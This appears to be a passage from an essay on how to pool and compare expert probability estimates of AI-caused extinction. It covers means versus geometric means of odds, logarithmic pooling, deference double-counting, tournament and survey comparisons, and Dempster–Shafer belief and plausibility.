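The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, so changing one answer from one in a thousand to one in a billion barely affects it. The same change can affect the geometric mean of odds much more. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others answer, as long as nobody answers 100%. Seven people in the tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0%, so using the geometric mean there would require leaving them out or replacing their zeros with an invented small number, and that choice could easily determine the result.

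Logarithmic pooling can also depend on how a survey divides the outcomes. Suppose Ann gives extinction 1% and permanent loss of control 19%, while Ben gives them 19% and 1%. Both put the total risk at 20%. If they are asked only about the total, the pooled answer is 20%. If they are asked about extinction, loss of control and neither, the pooled probabilities of the two disasters add up to only 9.8%. The total falls because the method pulls the pooled probability of each disaster towards the lower of the two estimates.

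### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right choice if one person's estimate is correct and nobody knows whose. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the law of total probability gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean also suits decisions about large losses. If one surveyor tells a homeowner that the roof has a 50% chance of falling in tonight, and another says it has almost none, the mean is about 25%, which is high enough that the homeowner should sleep somewhere else.

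Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the mean as a fair procedure rather than as a way to find the truth. With a mean, the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities members gave for that event, so adding other outcomes to the list, as in Ann and Ben's survey, can't change it. When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted means are the only rules that have this property and also keep the members' probabilities when everyone gives the same ones.

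But each person's weight then has to be the same for every event. An organiser can't give machine learning researchers more weight on what AI will be able to do and national security staff more weight on how governments will respond, because the group's probabilities might no longer add up. The organiser could instead pool the answers to each part separately and calculate the overall risk from the results.

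Dietrich and List think the best pooling rule for finding the truth depends on where people's information comes from. They favour logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. Its main advantage is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling the estimates and then updating the result on new information gives the same answer as updating each estimate and then pooling.

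Suppose the five people learn something that they all agree doubles the odds of catastrophe. The mean of their probabilities rises to 29.4% if they pool first and then update, but to 24.0% if they each update before pooling. Anyone who controls when the news comes out could therefore influence the group's answer. The geometric mean of odds rises from 4.4% to 8.4% in either order. The median also ends at the same figure, 9.5%, in either order, at least for a yes-or-no question and an odd number of people.

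External Bayesianity is less attractive when people disagree about what the news means. Sceptics and people worried about AI often disagree about this, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked both groups what would change their minds. If one person had confidently predicted the news and another had thought it nearly impossible, the first should get more weight afterwards, but a rule that always gives everyone the same weight doesn't allow for that.

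Neither kind of average works when people have different private information. Suppose two people both start at 1%, then each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, so the group's estimate should be above 10%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases. For a yes-or-no question with a shared starting point, the rule is

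pooled odds = starting odds × (o₁ / starting odds) × … × (oₙ / starting odds)

This gives the two people a combined probability of 55%.

AI risk falls between these cases. Most of the arguments are public, but company staff may have seen systems that nobody outside their company has tested. Dietrich and List say that neither averaging nor multiplying is right when some people share information that others lack, and a survey that collects only probabilities can't show what information each respondent had.

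On about 850 ordinary yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight made a larger difference, lowering the mean's score to 0.122. The geometric mean may have done well partly because it gives more extreme answers than the mean, which helps when forecasters are too cautious. For a rare catastrophe, a more extreme answer is one closer to zero, and nobody knows whether estimates of AI risk need a correction in that direction.

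### Counting the same opinion twice

Hinton's two numbers show how much listening to other people can change an estimate. If many survey respondents adjust their estimates this way, averaging their all-things-considered beliefs can count some opinions several times.

If the person who said 60% in the same group of five is famous, the other four might each move halfway towards that figure without learning anything new about AI. The five answers would then be about 30%, 31%, 33%, 40% and 60%, and the mean would rise from 17.2% to 38.6%. The famous person's opinion would carry three-fifths of the weight in the mean instead of one-fifth.

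If all five instead move halfway towards the group's mean, the mean stays at 17.2%, but the median rises from 5% to 11.1% and the geometric mean of odds from 4.4% to 15.0%. The answers now range from 8.7% to 38.6%, so the group seems to agree much more than it did. A reader who saw only these answers might take the agreement as a sign that the estimates are reliable.

Asking for independent impressions avoids most of this problem. A survey could also ask for both numbers, as METR's session with Hinton happened to do. The organisers could then average the independent impressions and compare them with the other answers to see how much people defer. Neither the large surveys nor the tournament separated the two.

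Averaging the tournament's figures with the earlier survey results that its participants had seen could also count some opinions twice.

### How widely answers spread within a group

The tournament's medians don't show how widely individual estimates varied. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero. Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest probability given by any reviewer of Carlsmith's argument, would not have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates.

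Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. The 15 people who studied long-run risks in general agreed most closely, but their answers for 2100 still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of answers from all experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

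Ratios between estimates were larger for nearer deadlines. The AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Their median was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. But the difference between the two medians fell from 2.6 percentage points for 2100 to 0.02 for 2030.

A hundred-billion-fold range makes less difference to most decisions than its size suggests. Someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion and someone who puts it at one in a hundred million would both advise a government to focus on other problems. Experiments on answer formats also suggest that people find it hard to tell such small numbers apart. The disagreement between 0.1% and 30% is much smaller as a ratio but has far larger consequences.

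The spread also makes the choice between mean and median more important. At least one superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at about 10%. Averaged across 88 people, that answer alone makes the mean at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median of 0.0001%. Both are correct summaries of the same forecasts. An organisation that publishes only one of them should also report how many people gave answers above thresholds such as 1% and 10%.

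### Which results can be compared

The main surveys and the tournament differ in almost everything that affects an answer. For example, Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, while the tournament's AI experts were about 30 specialists. The table gives each group's median.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Who answered | Reward for accuracy | Median |
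|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | None | 1,321 published AI researchers | None ($50 for taking part) | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | Within 100 years | None | 655 published AI researchers | None ($50 for taking part) | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | None | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 published AI researchers | None ($50 for taking part) | 5% |
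| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 29 AI experts | Only for predicting others' answers | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters | Only for predicting others' answers | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | 30 AI experts | Only for predicting others' answers | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters | Only for predicting others' answers | 2.13% |
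| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | Experts from industry, academia and policy | Nobody can score the answer before 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Same panel | Nobody can score the answer before 2100 | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 59 attendees working on existential risk | None reported | 25% |

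A direct comparison needs two results that differ in only one respect. Few pairs qualify.

| Pair | Directly comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament, on the same event | Yes | Only the group differs |
| AI Impacts' basic and 100-year wordings | Yes | The organisers assigned them at random, and only the deadline differs |
| LEAP with and without rapid progress | Yes | Only the condition differs |
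| AI Impacts' basic wording in 2022 and 2023 | Nearly | The wording is the same, but the 2023 round invited authors from more venues |
| Tournament AI experts (12%) and LEAP experts (5%) | No | The event is nearly the same, but the kind of expert and the year both differ |
| AI Impacts (5%) and tournament AI experts on extinction (3%) | No | Only AI Impacts' question includes disempowerment, and the deadlines differ |
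| AI Impacts (5%) and LEAP without a condition (5%) | No | One event includes a bloodless loss of control, and the other requires about 800 million deaths |
| AI Impacts (5%) and the summit (25%) | No | The summit asked about every cause, and its guests already worked on existential risk |

Extinction is only part of the wider event in AI Impacts' question, so people who put extinction at 3% could easily put the wider event at 5%. The gap between the two figures is therefore very weak evidence that the tournament's AI experts were less worried. Equal figures are no better as evidence of agreement, because LEAP's experts and AI Impacts' researchers gave 5% to different events.

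Lists of estimates that leave out these details can mislead even careful readers. Hadshar lists the tournament's forecasts beside Toby Ord's 10% but warns that Ord was estimating a broader kind of catastrophe, by 2120 instead of 2100. The same list includes an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which gave a 5% probability both to superintelligent AI killing a billion people and to its causing human extinction. People might not have the same event clearly in mind even if the questions were worded identically.

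### Asking for belief and plausibility

Instead of choosing an average, one can show the disagreement by reporting a range, which could be 0.1% to 60% for the five people in the example. *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of the subject, covers imprecise probabilities of this kind as well as the usual pooling rules.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

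Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are three different questions you could answer about the next roll:

- Your *belief* in a star is 1/6, because there is only one side that you know has a star.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly don't have one.
- A reasonable *probability* is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star.

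Belief and plausibility differ because there are three sides you haven't seen. If you saw them all, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal. This use of belief and plausibility comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and plausibility is the first and third combined. Two experts could both be 20% certain of catastrophe, but its plausibility would be 100% for an expert whose other 80% is ignorance and 20% for one whose other 80% is certainty that it won't happen.

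The distinction has large effects when Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

or 32%. This is like two independent witnesses who accuse the same suspect, one with a 15% chance of being reliable and the other with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one is reliable is 32%, and an unreliable witness provides no evidence that the suspect is innocent.

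If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the calculation has three parts. The chance that both sources point to catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, the chance that both point to safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule throws away the conflict and rescales what is left:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) ≈ 0.042

So the same two experts have a combined belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule, a rival method, counts the conflict as ignorance. It gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

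The 4.2% also depends on the probabilities the experts started with. Dietrich and List's multiplication rule gives that figure if both started at 50%, so that each has found independent evidence *against* catastrophe. If both had started at 10%, their evidence would point towards catastrophe and the combined probability would be 28%. If they had started at 1%, it would be 81%. Hardly anyone starts out thinking catastrophe is as likely as not, so 4.2% isn't a sensible default.

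Adding more experts makes the results stranger. Suppose ten people are each 5% certain of catastrophe. If the other 95% is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 40%, and with a hundred people it would be over 99%. If the other 95% is certainty of safety, the combined belief of ten people is below one in a trillion. Both calculations treat each person as an independent source of evidence, but survey respondents who have read the same arguments are not independent.

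Lohn recognises this and sensibly recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have looked at the same evidence, but wrongly explains external Bayesianity as meaning that the order in which someone combines the experts doesn't matter. It means that the order of pooling and updating on new information doesn't matter. The order in which experts are combined does matter in equal-weight logarithmic pooling, because pooling A with B and then pooling the result with C gives C half the total weight, while starting with A and C gives it to B. The same is true of ordinary averaging.

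Converting between Lohn's numbers and a probability also depends partly on the method chosen. Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 1/3 for the die. Assuming that each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or be blank gives 5/12, about 42%. The choice matters more when ignorance is greater. With 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance, Lohn's method gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives 49.9%.

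Lohn uses such numbers to suggest that two groups could disagree less than their probabilities imply. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the initial medians were 0.1% and 25% respectively. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence that it wouldn't happen. But Lohn acknowledges that the reasons the groups gave suggest the concerned participants also saw more evidence for catastrophe.

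Lohn also concedes that the rules for combining evidence can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that none is always best. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

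Lohn also accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody knows. They could be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice using. Lohn had not seen anyone apply these measures to AI risk, so there is no evidence yet that experts would estimate them more consistently than probabilities.

The two extra questions are worth asking even without the arithmetic. If an expert says "25%, but I have almost no evidence either way", a minister learns how little evidence is behind the figure, and might reasonably fund research before doing anything expensive. Plausibility alone would be a poor guide to policy. For someone who knows nothing about AI, the plausibility of catastrophe can be close to 100%, but it would be just as plausible that aggressive action would make things worse. Lohn nevertheless suggests that such alarming figures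 might motivate more aggressive action.
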